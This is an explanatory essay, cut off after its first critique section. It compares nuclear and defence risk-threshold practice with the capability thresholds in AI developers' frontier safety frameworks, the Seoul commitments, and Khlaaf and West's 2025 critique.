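# Whether loosened national-security risk thresholds for AI weaken later regulation

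## What a risk threshold is and how nuclear and defence engineers set them

Regulators of dangerous technology have to decide how much risk they will accept before they can call anything safe. In nuclear power, aviation and the chemical industry, that limit is often a number, such as the yearly chance that an accident kills somebody who lives near a plant. Artificial intelligence (AI) has no generally agreed number of this kind. Since 2023 the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, among them Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, have instead written their own policies, which list the abilities they consider dangerous and the protections they will add once a model has them. California, the European Union and the US government have since drawn on these policies or set tests of their own.

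In April 2025, Khlaaf and West of the AI Now Institute, a policy research organisation, objected to this arrangement in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*. They argued that developers had taken over a decision that belongs to society, that defence bodies were adopting the developers' weaker standards, and that civilian rules could weaken too. They judged AI policy against the practice that nuclear and defence engineers developed during and after the Cold War. Most of the vocabulary of the dispute comes from that practice.

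### Tolerances, thresholds and capabilities

A risk tolerance is the amount of risk that a society or a person is willing to bear. A risk threshold is a rule, derived from that tolerance, that sets the level of risk above which somebody has to act. Ideally, a threshold specifies a harm, a period and a probability. For example, it might require that the chance of an accident at a nuclear plant killing any given neighbour be no more than 1 in 100,000 a year.

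A capability threshold describes what a model can do, such as giving an untrained person real help in making a biological weapon. Once a model fits the description, its developer is supposed to apply stronger safeguards. The description does not say how likely harm is. To get from the ability to a risk, an analyst would have to multiply three things: the number of people who attempt such an attack in a year, the increase in their chance of success when they have the model, and the deaths that a successful attack causes. A capability threshold bears only on the second of these, and usually without a figure. A frontier safety framework is the published policy in which a developer lists its capability thresholds, explains how it tests for them and states what it will do when a model reaches one. ("Frontier" here means the most capable models of the day.)

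A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. Regulators in several industries approve systems on the basis of safety cases. Society or its representatives first decide how much risk to tolerate, and a risk analysis turns that tolerance into a threshold. The safety case then has to show that the system meets the threshold, using methods such as fault tree analysis, which works backwards from an accident to the combinations of failures that could cause it. Khlaaf and West insist on this order. In their view, a safety case can support the claim that a system meets a target but cannot set the target.

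"Lowering" a threshold can mean permitting more risk or less. When Khlaaf and West write of "lowered safety and security thresholds", they mean standards that permit more risk. But a developer that lowers a capability threshold from "can design a new pathogen" to "can help a novice copy a known one" has become stricter, because less capable models now trigger the safeguards. A regulator that lowers the permitted chance of death from one in 10,000 to one in 100,000 has also become stricter. It is clearer to use "loosen" for permitting more risk and "tighten" for permitting less, whichever way the number or description moves.

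"National-security risk" is also ambiguous, and this ambiguity does more harm. It can mean the risk that armed forces will rely on AI that doesn't work well enough. If a model mistranslates an intercepted phone call, for example, a strike may hit the wrong house. It can also mean the risk that a commercial model will help an attacker, by finding flaws in software or explaining how to make a weapon. Engineers can study the first risk by measuring how often a system fails at its job, but the second depends on what hostile people would do with a system that works. Making a model more accurate can reduce the first risk and increase the second, because the same improvement that helps an army translate calls also makes the model more useful to a criminal.

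### Chauncey Starr's two scales of risk

Chauncey Starr, a nuclear and electrical engineer, worked on the Manhattan Project and later on commercial reactors. He helped found quantitative risk analysis, and Khlaaf and West treat him as their main authority.

Starr divided risk analysis into a scientific part and a public policy part. The scientific part estimates what can go wrong, how often, and how many people it would hurt. Deciding whether a risk is acceptable is a matter of public policy, because it depends on what people value and how they see the danger. According to Khlaaf and West, he held that in a democracy the technologist's job ends with quantifying the risk. He regarded experts who also make the decision as a sign of an autocratic society.

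Starr also distinguished two ways of adding up harm. On the individual scale, harm concentrated on one person counts for more than the same amount spread across many, so one person disabled for a year is worse than 365 people disabled for a day each. The societal scale measures total harm. Starr thought that autocratic governments and military organisations rely too heavily on the societal scale, to preserve the regime, while democracies mix the two.

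Individual risk now means the yearly probability that a particular person dies, and societal risk means the probability of an event that kills many. Regulators usually want a limit on each, because either one alone can miss something. In 1981, for example, the Atomic Industrial Forum, a trade association, proposed that a reactor should add less than 1 in 100,000 to the most exposed neighbour's yearly risk of death. It also proposed a limit of 0.1 expected deaths a year across the whole population for each 1,000 megawatts of capacity. Both figures appear in *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, a history that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, published in August 2025.

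Suppose that a 1,000-megawatt plant has 100 neighbours, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of dying from an accident there. The expected toll is 100 × 0.0001, or 0.01 deaths a year, which is well below the population limit, but each neighbour bears ten times the permitted individual risk. If the same plant were beside a city of a million people, each with a one in a million chance per year, every resident's risk would be well below the individual limit, but the expected toll would be one death a year, ten times the population limit.

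*Risk Criteria for Nuclear Power Plants* (Starr, 1981) proposed an upper bound of about 10⁻⁴ deaths per person per year, or 100 deaths a year per million people. Starr, then at the Electric Power Research Institute, the research body of the US utilities, chose this bound because people normally accept risks of that size in daily life. He also proposed a much stricter target for designers, so that the gap between the two would absorb the uncertainty in the estimates. Because people living near a plant bear most of the risk, he wanted them to receive compensation, which the operator would treat as a running cost.

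The stricter target contains an arithmetical error. Starr gave it as 10⁻⁸ and described it as 0.1 deaths a year per million people, but 10⁻⁸ is 0.01 per million, and 0.1 per million would be 10⁻⁷. The error appears in the abstract of his 1981 article, so Khlaaf and West quote him correctly when they repeat it. The NRC's history also repeats it.

Readers at the time took the exponent as the intended figure. Solomon and Nelson (1982), in *An Evaluation of Alternative Safety Criteria for Nuclear Power Plants*, a review for the RAND Corporation, listed Starr's goal as 10⁻⁸ and noted that it was 10,000 times lower than his upper limit. Starr's own comparison also supports 10⁻⁸, though less firmly. He described the target as about a hundredth of the minimal risk from natural hazards, which gives 10⁻⁸ if natural hazards kill roughly one person in a million each year. Solomon and Nelson worried more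 about the gap between the goal and the limit than about the slip, because they thought a factor as large as 10,000 might cancel the benefit of having a number at all.

### How the Nuclear Regulatory Commission arrived at its goals

American reactors ran for many years without such a number. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 required "adequate protection" of public health and safety, and Congress left the regulator to define the term. Engineers imagined a set of serious accidents, made pessimistic assumptions about each, and designed the plant to withstand them, with several layers of protection in case one layer failed. According to the NRC history, nobody directly addressed the question "how safe is safe enough?" or quantified the remaining risk.

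One reason the quantitative goals came late is that nobody had a method for estimating the overall risk of an American power reactor until October 1975, when a government report called the Reactor Safety Study provided the first one. In March 1979, one of the reactors at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Both the President's commission on the accident and the NRC's own inquiry told the agency to spell out its safety philosophy. The quantitative goals therefore date from the years after the accident, not the height of the arms race, which weakens the idea that Cold War engineers fixed their limits before they built.

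The NRC's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of outside experts, produced the first full proposal in October 1980. For each kind of risk, it proposed an upper limit that no plant could exceed and a lower goal to aim for. For the most exposed neighbour, the yearly chance of an early death had an upper limit of five in a million and a goal of one in a million. Both figures were five times as high for a later death from cancer. The committee based its limits for society as a whole on a comparison with coal. It estimated that pollution from a coal plant killed between 10 and 200 people for every 10 billion kilowatt-hours, a little more than a large reactor generates in a year. For the same amount of nuclear power, it set the upper limit for delayed cancer deaths at 10, the bottom of that range, and the goal at fewer than two.

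The committee also gave extra weight to catastrophes, using a coefficient of 1.2 for early deaths. Applied as an exponent, this makes an accident that kills 1,000 people count as if it had killed about 4,000. Solomon and Nelson opposed any such adjustment. They thought a further penalty for size would double-count the indirect harms of a disaster, such as evacuation and lost jobs, if analysts had already included them.

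Under this proposal, operators who met the limits would still have to make improvements that were worth their cost, up to $1 million for each delayed cancer death averted and $5 million for each early death. American nuclear engineers call this principle "as low as reasonably achievable". British safety engineers usually say "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. An operator whose plant is already below the upper limit must keep reducing risk until the next improvement would cost far more than it is worth.

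The NRC removed parts of ALARP from its own text over successive revisions. In its February 1982 draft, the Commission stated that risks to society should be as low as reasonably achievable, but it dropped those words from the revised statement of 1983. The 1983 version kept a cost test of $1,000 for each person-rem averted (a person-rem is a unit of radiation dose added up over a population), but applied it mainly to plants that missed one of the safety goals. Plants that met every objective would need no further cost-benefit analysis. The final statement of August 1986 omitted the cost test.

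Two qualitative goals and two numerical ones remained in 1986. Under the qualitative goals, a plant should add no significant risk to any individual's life and health, and its risk to society should be comparable to or less than that from other practical ways of generating electricity. Under the numerical goals, an average person within a mile of the plant should face a risk of prompt death from a reactor accident of no more than 0.1% of their risk from all other accidents. For the population within ten miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should not exceed 0.1% of the cancer risk from all other causes. Risk analysts generally use a figure of about five deaths per 10,000 Americans each year from other accidents, which puts the limit on prompt death at about 5 × 10⁻⁷ a year. That is about 200 times stricter than Starr's upper bound and 50 times looser than his target.

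The goals' limited legal weight matters for any comparison with AI. Travers (2001), then the NRC's most senior staff member, noted in *Modified Reactor Safety Goal Policy Statement* that the policy "was not a regulation", although it influenced later regulatory work. The 1986 statement ruled out using the goals as the sole basis for a licensing decision. A plant got its licence by complying with detailed rules on design and operation, and the NRC used the goals to help judge whether those rules were good enough.

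The other feature of the 1983 statement is that it left out sabotage and the diversion of nuclear material, on the ground that there was no basis for measuring those risks. The most developed set of public risk thresholds in the United States therefore excluded deliberate attack. Thresholds of this kind suit the question of whether an army's AI is reliable much better than the danger that somebody will use a commercial model to do harm. For that danger, critics of capability thresholds are asking for a kind of number that nuclear regulators declined to supply.

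### The military risk matrix and Safety Integrity Levels

Defence engineers in the United States work from a different document, MIL-STD-882, the Department of Defense's standard for system safety. It tells them to eliminate hazards where they can and to reduce the risk from the rest. For each remaining hazard they judge how bad the worst credible result would be and how likely it is, and read the level of risk from a matrix. The 2012 edition, 882E, has this one:

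| Probability | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

A hazard is "catastrophic" if it could kill or permanently disable somebody. "Remote" means unlikely but possible during the life of the item, and an appendix gives an optional range of between one in a thousand and one in a million. So a fault that could kill a crew member, with a one in 10,000 chance over the life of the aircraft, is both catastrophic and remote, which makes it a "serious" risk.

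The matrix determines who has to accept a risk. A programme manager can sign for a medium or low risk, but a high one goes up to a senior acquisition executive. This is a threshold in the sense that somebody must act, but the department can still field a dangerous system if a sufficiently senior official agrees. The threshold can be loosened through the ratings that engineers give or the seniority of the person who signs, and an outsider would find either change hard to see.

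Civilian industry has a more arithmetical method. Many hazardous processes depend on a safety function, an automatic system that does nothing until something goes wrong and then has to work. Engineers grade these functions by Safety Integrity Level (SIL), a scale from the international standard IEC 61508. Khlaaf and West give the bands as an example of what a proper threshold looks like:

| Level | Works when needed | Probability of failure on demand | Risk reduction factor |
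|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 4 | more than 99.99% | 0.001% to 0.01% | 10,000 to 100,000 |
| SIL 3 | 99.9% to 99.99% | 0.01% to 0.1% | 1,000 to 10,000 |
| SIL 2 | 99% to 99.9% | 0.1% to 1% | 100 to 1,000 |
| SIL 1 | 90% to 99% | 1% to 10% | 10 to 100 |

Take a chemical vessel in which the pressure rises dangerously 0.1 times a year, or once in ten years. If the automatic shutdown fails at that moment, the vessel bursts. Suppose that the regulator will tolerate a burst 5 × 10⁻⁵ times a year, which is once in 20,000 years. The permitted failure rate of the shutdown is the tolerable frequency of accidents divided by the frequency of the hazard:

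5 × 10⁻⁵ ÷ 0.1 = 5 × 10⁻⁴, or 0.05% of demands.

The shutdown has to reduce the risk by a factor of 0.1 ÷ (5 × 10⁻⁵) = 2,000. This factor and its inverse, 5 × 10⁻⁴, both fall in the band for level 3, so the engineer knows what to build and what to prove in the safety case.

The same calculation shows what loosening a threshold means. If the regulator tolerates ten times as many bursts, 5 × 10⁻⁴ a year, the shutdown may fail on 0.5% of demands and a cheaper level 2 system will pass, even though the vessel is unchanged. The result is just as sensitive to the frequency of pressure surges. If they turn out to happen every year instead of every ten years, the original tolerance requires risk to be reduced by a factor of 20,000, which is level 4.

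An army that wanted to use AI for one defined task could in principle supply both inputs, by deciding how many wrong results it will tolerate and counting how often the situation arises. For attacks with a commercial model, the frequency of the hazard is the number of people who will try, which nobody can measure with much confidence. This makes a threshold for misuse harder to write than one for a pressure vessel. A developer should still state how much harm it will tolerate, because it chooses that input rather than measuring it.

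### How democratic the nuclear limits were

Khlaaf and West describe the American limits as largely the product of broad democratic deliberation. The NRC did hold workshops in Palo Alto and Harpers Ferry in 1981, where people from industry, universities and public interest groups discussed the options. It then published a draft for comment in 1982 and tried the revised goals for two years before settling on a final text. Many industry commenters wanted the limit set at 1% of other risks, ten times looser, but the Commission kept it at 0.1%.

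Elected politicians, however, had little to do with the numbers. The advisory committee suggested in 1979 asking Congress for its views, but appointed commissioners adopted the goals. The earliest discussions took place among specialists. The advisory committee's subcommittee on risk met at an airport hotel in Inglewood, California, on 1 July 1980 to hear proposals from industry. Notice of the meeting had appeared about two weeks before in the Federal Register, the government's official gazette. According to the transcript (NRC, 1980), the chairman, David Okrent, said that no member of the public had sent in written comments or asked to speak.

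The first speaker that day was Mr Zebroski of the Nuclear Safety Analysis Center, an industry body. He complained that regulating by public perception meant regulating by "a kind of mob rule". He wanted a goal that "emotionally stable" laymen could understand and accept, though he conceded that one of the commissioners had disliked that phrase. Later in the talk he called public perception a necessary force in the regulation of risk. His position still differed from Starr's rule that the technologist supplies the numbers and society decides. These remarks come from only one preparatory meeting, and the workshops of the following year had a wider membership.

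Solomon and Nelson collected about 90 safety criteria that experts and organisations had proposed over ten years, and concluded that the choice of a criterion was "highly subjective". They described their own recommended range in the same words. The acceptable frequency of a core melt ranged from 5 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.5 × 10⁻³ per reactor per year, a 9,000-fold difference, and the acceptable risk to an individual neighbour ranged from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁴. Proposers could give equally plausible reasons for criteria that were orders of magnitude apart, or quite different reasons for the same criterion. All the proposed limits on individual risk were also higher than the risk that the Reactor Safety Study had already estimated for existing plants, so on that estimate none of them would have forced an operator to change anything.

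Critics also objected to Starr's method for finding out what the public would accept. Otway and Cohen (1975), in *Revealed Preferences*, described the two available methods, which were to survey people or to infer their preferences from recorded statistics. Starr had used the second in 1969. Its merit is that it relies on what people do rather than what they say, but it treats a risk that people put up with as one they have agreed to, and it gives nobody a chance to object. Kristin Shrader-Frechette (1991), in *Risk and Rationality*, went further and made a philosophical case for "populist reforms" of how societies evaluate risk.

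These doubts weaken the claim about democracy more than the claim about method. A public agency that sold no reactors published its numerical threshold, took objections from the people who would bear the risk and the companies that would have to comply, and revised the text in response. Whether or not this process counts as democratic deliberation, it provides a standard for judging a developer's own safety framework.

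## 2023 and 2024: developers write their own thresholds and governments endorse the practice

When the first frontier safety framework appeared in September 2023, no public agency had set a risk threshold for general-purpose AI models. The British government asked developers that year to publish their own safety policies. Its *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* described the practices officials hoped to see and warned that some might prove technically infeasible. The White House had secured voluntary commitments from the leading companies in July. Neither government set a numerical limit on tolerable harm.

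Companies had practical reasons to go first. They could test a model before anyone else had access to it, and the systems that worried them did not exist yet. Anthropic compared the task to "building the airplane while flying it", because nobody could specify detailed safeguards for an untrained model. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, wrote in its *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) that conventional risk management may not be adequate for the most severe risks of the most advanced models, and that the frameworks therefore add a layer of scrutiny. These reasons explain why a regulator would have needed the developers' knowledge, but not why developers should also decide how much risk is acceptable, a decision Starr had reserved for the public.

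### The first three frameworks

Anthropic (2023) modelled its Responsible Scaling Policy on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous pathogens. Each AI Safety Level (ASL) describes what a model can do and the precautions it requires. ASL-1 covers systems that obviously cannot cause a catastrophe, such as a chess program. The policy defines a catastrophe as thousands of deaths, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, that an AI model directly causes and that would not have happened without it. Anthropic placed Claude 2, then its current model, at ASL-2, which covers models that show early signs of dangerous abilities but are too unreliable to be much use to an attacker. It also defined ASL-3 and promised to define ASL-4 before it trained an ASL-3 model.

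A model could reach ASL-3 by showing early signs of copying itself without human help, which Anthropic measured as a 50% success rate on a list of tasks. It could also reach ASL-3 if access to it would "substantially increase the risk of deliberately-caused catastrophic harm" compared with search engines and textbooks. Anthropic did not say how large an increase was substantial, so the amount of risk it would tolerate depended on the baseline. If attackers already had a one in a million chance of causing such a catastrophe each year, a model that doubled the chance would add one in a million. If the chance were already one in a thousand, doubling it would add a thousand times as much risk. *Responsible Scaling*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), noted that some of Anthropic's thresholds were relative in this way and judged that they probably exceeded the maximum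 range it used for societal risk.

Anthropic did exclude one thing from the baseline. The models of other companies would not count, because a competitor's dangerous model "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to" pose the same danger. The purpose was to avoid a race to the bottom. (Competitors came up again in later versions, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has an appendix on them.)

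If a model reached a new level before the safeguards were ready, Anthropic would pause training or delay release. It promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause, and to change the policy only with its board's approval. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* welcomed the British government's support for such policies and called the pause perhaps the most notable part of Anthropic's own policy. As the one exception, Anthropic could envisage "a substantial loosening of these restrictions", in consultation with governments, if a reckless actor such as a rogue state was about to cause a global catastrophe with AI.

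Three months later, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) introduced a scale of low, medium, high and critical risk in four areas: cybersecurity, persuasion, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. A model was high-risk in the CBRN category if it gave "meaningfully improved assistance that enables anyone with basic training in a relevant field" to create a CBRN threat, or if it enabled an expert to develop a new one. It was critical if it could help people with no training create a known CBRN threat.

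OpenAI would grade each model before and after adding safeguards. It could release a model only if its grade with safeguards was medium or below, and continue developing it only if that grade was high or below. OpenAI could therefore still release a model capable of coaching a biology student through making a weapon if refusals, filters or a restricted list of customers lowered its grade to medium.

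OpenAI called its risk levels "speculative". In a forum post, *OpenAI preparedness framework*, Zach Stein-Perlman, a commentator on AI companies' safety policies, welcomed the framework's structure. A day later he added that the high and critical thresholds were far too loose. He thought a system could plausibly kill everyone without reaching the critical threshold in any area, and he asked for counterarguments.

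OpenAI's framework was unusually clear about who would decide. An internal team would run the tests and an advisory group of staff would make recommendations. The chief executive or a delegate would make the final decision, with or without the group, and the board could reverse it. OpenAI also promised independent audits of its test results, but no one outside the company had a say in setting the risk thresholds.

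Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* followed in May 2024. It listed seven "critical capability levels", each the minimum ability a model would need to play a part in severe harm. The level for amateurs in biology applied to a model capable of "significantly enabling a non-expert to develop known biothreats". The others covered expert biologists, cyberattacks, autonomous action and the automation of AI research.

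Google DeepMind gave itself more discretion than its competitors did. If a model reached the thresholds in its warning tests before safeguards were ready, the company would pause development or deployment "or implement additional protocols", such as more precise tests, to make sure that no model crossed a critical level unprotected. It described several grades of security and deployment protection but had not yet matched them to the critical levels. Dragan, King and Dafoe added that any plan should weigh benefits against risks, since safeguards may slow innovation and restrict access (*Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework*, 2024).

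One grade of protection in Google DeepMind's framework came closer to an engineering threshold than anything in the other two frameworks. The company would aim to keep the number of incidents below a target set in advance, and would release the model only after testers had shown that the safeguards met that target. But it would base the target on a safety case, whereas Khlaaf and West insist that the target come first.

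### How an if-then commitment works

All three companies made the same kind of promise. If a model can do a certain dangerous thing, the developer must have certain protections in place before training it further or releasing it. In *Silent Revision*, a study of how these documents change, Zhu (2026) credits the idea of "if-then commitments" to Holden Karnofsky, a writer on AI risk.

A commitment of this kind does not depend on a forecast. Anthropic admitted that it did not know how much larger a model would have to be before it posed a significant risk of catastrophe. People who disagree about whether dangerous abilities will arrive can still agree on what to do if they do, and the strictest safeguards impose little burden until then. Anthropic also presented its levels as an incentive to improve safety, because a company that wanted to keep training more powerful models would first have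 to solve the relevant safety problems.

For this to work, the developer has to notice the dangerous ability in time. Anthropic therefore designed its warning tests to trigger early. It would repeat them every three months, and whenever "effective compute" (the computing power used in training, adjusted for improvements in method) had grown fourfold. Suppose a model becomes dangerous at 600 units of effective compute. Anthropic wanted a sixfold safety buffer, so the tests should trigger at 100 units. In the worst case, it tests the model at 99 units, finds nothing, and tests again at 396, still well below 600. Google DeepMind also planned a sixfold buffer but aimed to test only at every sixfold increase. In its worst case, the second test would come at 594 units, just short of the danger point. OpenAI planned to test at every doubling but did not specify a buffer.

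This arithmetic assumes that abilities grow fairly smoothly with effective compute and that the tests reveal everything a model can do. Anthropic conceded that nobody could yet put a firm upper limit on what a generative model can do.

### Capability thresholds and probabilities of harm

The numbers in the developers' frameworks measured ability, though the developers could have written the "if" as a probability of harm. Anthropic used the 50% success rate, OpenAI rated a model as medium-risk in cybersecurity if it more than doubled an attacker's productivity, and Google DeepMind gave a threefold increase in the pace of algorithmic progress as an example of a critical level. None of the three stated how likely a catastrophe would have to be before the company stopped.

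The main reason for basing thresholds on capabilities is that developers can test for them. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found that capability thresholds were the most common kind in developers' frameworks, and noted that a risk model covering every possible scenario is extremely difficult to build. It also recommended that a threshold be specific enough that several evaluators with the same resources would reach the same verdict. A threshold of 50% success on listed tasks could meet that standard, but one worded as "substantially increase the risk" probably could not. Choosing capabilities over probabilities therefore did not by itself make the thresholds easy to apply.

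Specialists from nuclear power, aviation and AI discussed the same problem at the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025. According to *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, an account on the website of the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, they considered the US aviation standard, which limits failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing to one in a billion per flight-hour. Some participants thought that AI could not have an equivalent yet, because there is little data on past incidents and a general-purpose model has too many possible uses. Others replied that nuclear power was also new when people began discussing thresholds for it. That is a fair answer for accidents, although the NRC adopted its goals only after analysts could estimate a reactor's overall risk. It is a weaker answer for misuse, because the NRC's goals left out sabotage. Participants also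 warned that a precise probability can hide the value judgement behind it.

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung argued in 2024 for using both risk thresholds and capability thresholds. They considered risk thresholds more principled but harder to evaluate reliably. They recommended that a company define how much risk it will accept, use that figure to help set its capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds to make decisions.

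Suppose the limit is one additional catastrophic attack in 10,000 years and analysts expect 20 serious attempts a year. The model may add at most 10⁻⁴ ÷ 20, or 5 × 10⁻⁶, to each attempt's chance of success. Biologists would have to judge what kind of help produces an increase of that size, and the company would write its capability threshold to match. If the analysts expected 200 attempts, the permitted increase would fall to 5 × 10⁻⁷ and the company would have to tighten its threshold. Much of this would be guesswork, but outsiders could see the guesses and dispute them. None of the first three frameworks included such a calculation.

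Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung also regarded regulators as the most legitimate actors to define risk thresholds, and thought these thresholds should arguably play a more direct role if risk estimates became more reliable. Their support for capability thresholds was therefore conditional, since they recommended them as a practical substitute for risk thresholds that a public authority should eventually set.

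### What the Seoul commitments asked of companies and governments

On the opening day of the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, Britain and South Korea announced that 16 companies had agreed to a set of Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The companies included Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, xAI and China's Zhipu.ai. METR, a research non-profit that had advised Anthropic on its policy, noted in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) that only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already released detailed frameworks. The rest promised to publish theirs before the Paris summit.

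Under the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), which AGORA reproduces in full, each company would set its own thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable", and explain how it had chosen them. It could base them on capabilities, risk estimates, safeguards or the setting in which people would use the model. If nothing could keep the risk below the threshold, the company would not develop or deploy the model.

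Governments had an advisory role, and companies did not need their approval for a threshold. Companies were to define their thresholds with input from "trusted actors", including their home governments "as appropriate". They were also to give those governments, again as appropriate, details too sensitive to publish, and to explain how, "if at all", outsiders took part in assessing risks. In a press release, the UK government put this more strongly, saying that developers "will take input from governments and AI Safety Institutes". The commitments do not mention the institutes, and they leave room for a company to decide that a government's input is not appropriate.

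The next day, 27 countries and the European Union agreed to develop shared thresholds of their own. In the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, Michelle Donelan, the British technology secretary, said companies would establish the thresholds "beyond which they won't release their models", while countries would collaborate to "set thresholds where risks become severe". By Starr's account of risk analysis, this division is nearly backwards, because the companies held most of the evidence on severity but would decide what was tolerable.

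The companies carried out their part of the plan faster than the countries did. By March 2025, four more companies had joined the original 16, and 12 companies had published policies, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The countries had hoped to discuss proposals at the Paris summit, but afterward the OECD account still listed basic questions as open, including how to measure each type of threshold and what should happen when a model crosses one.

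Several people who endorsed the commitments did not regard them as a substitute for law. In the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, welcomed them but said other regulatory measures would obviously have to accompany them. Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, said they helped lay the foundation for domestic regulation. If he was right, weak company thresholds could also weaken the rules that governments built on them.

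### Anthropic's first major revision

The commitments allowed companies to change their approach as long as they published their reasons, and Anthropic did so five months later. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), version 2.0, took effect on 15 October. The main differences were these:

| Subject | Version 1.0, September 2023 | Version 2.0, October 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN weapons | Part of a general threshold: a substantial increase in the risk of deliberate catastrophe | Significant help for people with basic technical backgrounds in making and using the weapons |
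| Cyberattacks | Part of the same general threshold | No set threshold, but continuing assessment |
| Autonomy | Early signs of self-replication | Ability to do an entry-level AI researcher's job, or to speed up AI development dramatically |
| When to repeat the full tests | After a fourfold rise in effective compute, and every three months | After a fourfold rise, or six months of other improvements |
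| If safeguards are not ready | Pause training or delay release | Act promptly to reduce interim risk |

Some of the changes tightened the policy and others loosened it. Anthropic made the weapons threshold more specific about who would receive help and what they could do with it. It also accepted a stricter burden of proof, under which it would treat a model as having crossed a threshold unless it could show that the model was far enough below it. But it allowed more time between tests and stopped treating cyberattacks as an automatic trigger for stronger safeguards.

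The most important change concerned models that needed ASL-3 safeguards Anthropic could not implement immediately. In 2023, Anthropic had committed to pause in that situation. Under version 2.0, it would instead "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels" until the safeguards were in place. The policy still had a section on restricting deployment and further scaling, so a halt remained possible. An outsider with access to the company could check whether it had paused, but would have to judge whether risk was "acceptable", because Anthropic gave no figure for that level.

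In *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), Anthropic said it was keeping its core commitment not to train or deploy a model without safeguards that kept risks acceptable. It wanted a more flexible policy because AI was advancing too quickly for anyone to know which measures would suit future systems. It also drew on a review of the policy's first year, which had found some minor breaches. Staff had finished one set of tests three days late, and the rules on recording changes to placeholder tests were unclear. In some tests, standard techniques such as having the model reason step by step might have produced slightly better results. Anthropic concluded that these problems had posed minimal risk at most, and that it needed more flexible rules and better tracking of its own compliance.

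The review is a good argument for relaxing the test schedule, but it has little bearing on the pause. Anthropic's models were still well below the thresholds, so the company had never had to stop training because of one. If a warning test turned out to be too cautious, version 1.0 also allowed Anthropic to write a new one, update the policy and resume training.

The argument from uncertainty is stronger. A temporary measure might protect people as well as the official safeguard would, and in that case a pause would achieve nothing. But Anthropic would judge whether the measure was good enough, and it had a commercial interest in continuing. It also hoped its approach would be "exportable", so that other companies would adopt similar frameworks and regulators might find it useful.

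## April 2025: the argument that AI safety terms are weakening national security

AI companies had been writing their own thresholds for about a year and a half when Khlaaf and West published their objection. Khlaaf was a senior systems safety engineer at OpenAI from late 2020 to mid-2021 and was there when OpenAI developed risk assessments for its coding tool, Codex, according to the AI Now Institute's *How AI safety took a backseat to military money*.

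The paper compares frontier safety frameworks with the standards of nuclear and defence engineering. It does not track changes between versions of any framework, and the only Anthropic policy it cites dates from September 2023, although version 2.0 had been in force for six months. In the paper, "lowered" thresholds therefore means thresholds lower than those in other industries. The paper offers no evidence that a particular developer had become laxer over time.

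Their argument has five steps:

1. No public body has set a risk tolerance for AI, so developers set it themselves.
2. Developers have replaced the methods of safety engineering with capability evaluations, red-teaming and a redefined kind of safety case.
3. Defence bodies accept these replacements because they believe the United States is in an AI arms race with China.
4. The resulting systems are unreliable and easy to attack, so the race produces the military weakness that its advocates wanted to avoid.
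5. Military standards set precedents for civilian ones, so civilian oversight weakens too.

A reader can accept some of these claims and reject others. For example, an army might buy unreliable software because it is cheap, in which case claim 4 would hold without claim 3. Nobody seems to have published a point-by-point reply to the paper, but engineers and lawyers have since worked on most of the same questions.

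### Claim 1: developers decide how much risk is acceptable

By April 2025 no legislature or international body had said how much harm from AI it would accept. Khlaaf and West argue that companies and AI safety organisations therefore seized the power to decide this, including how many deaths are tolerable. Their evidence is mostly the frameworks themselves, along with press reports about the industry's influence in Washington.

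They are right about the absence, but "seized" is too strong. At the Seoul summit in 2024, governments invited companies to define the risks they would treat as intolerable. Governments handed over much of this decision willingly, and they could take it back by passing a law.

Khlaaf and West want new bodies, drawn from civil society, legislatures and the courts, to set the tolerances. They admit that this could take years or decades, and want armed forces to keep their existing standards until then. That interim rule is workable for a military translation tool, but it is little help to an official deciding whether a company may sell a model that is good at finding software flaws.

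Developers were still trying to shape public standards in 2026. In September, OpenAI said that the largest AI companies were working on their own standards body (eNCA, *AI giants pursue self-regulation as safety fears mount*, 2026). The following month, Anthropic was promoting a draft federal bill. According to Politico's description, quoted in Merchant's *We cannot under any circumstances let AI firms govern the future* (2026), the bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a "foreseeable, imminent risk" of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people.

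Merchant considers the bill self-serving, but its threshold for the size of the harm is much stricter than that of Anthropic's 2023 policy, which was concerned with thousands of deaths. The bill is weaker on likelihood. According to Politico, an official would have to show that the harm was imminent, and the bill gives no figure for how likely it must be.

West has made a related complaint about OpenAI. In the AI Now Institute's *What normal Americans, not AI companies, want for AI*, she points out that the company qualifies its calls for regulation, for example with a threshold that models must exceed, "thus excluding everything that they already have out in commercial use".

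Any public body that took over the decision would need technical help from the AI companies. Most expertise in frontier AI safety is inside them, according to a commentary in Fortune (2026) that supported a bill to create independent verification. But under Starr's division of labour, the companies would be needed only to estimate the risks, and could have no say in which risks are acceptable.

### Claim 2: capability tests have replaced safety engineering

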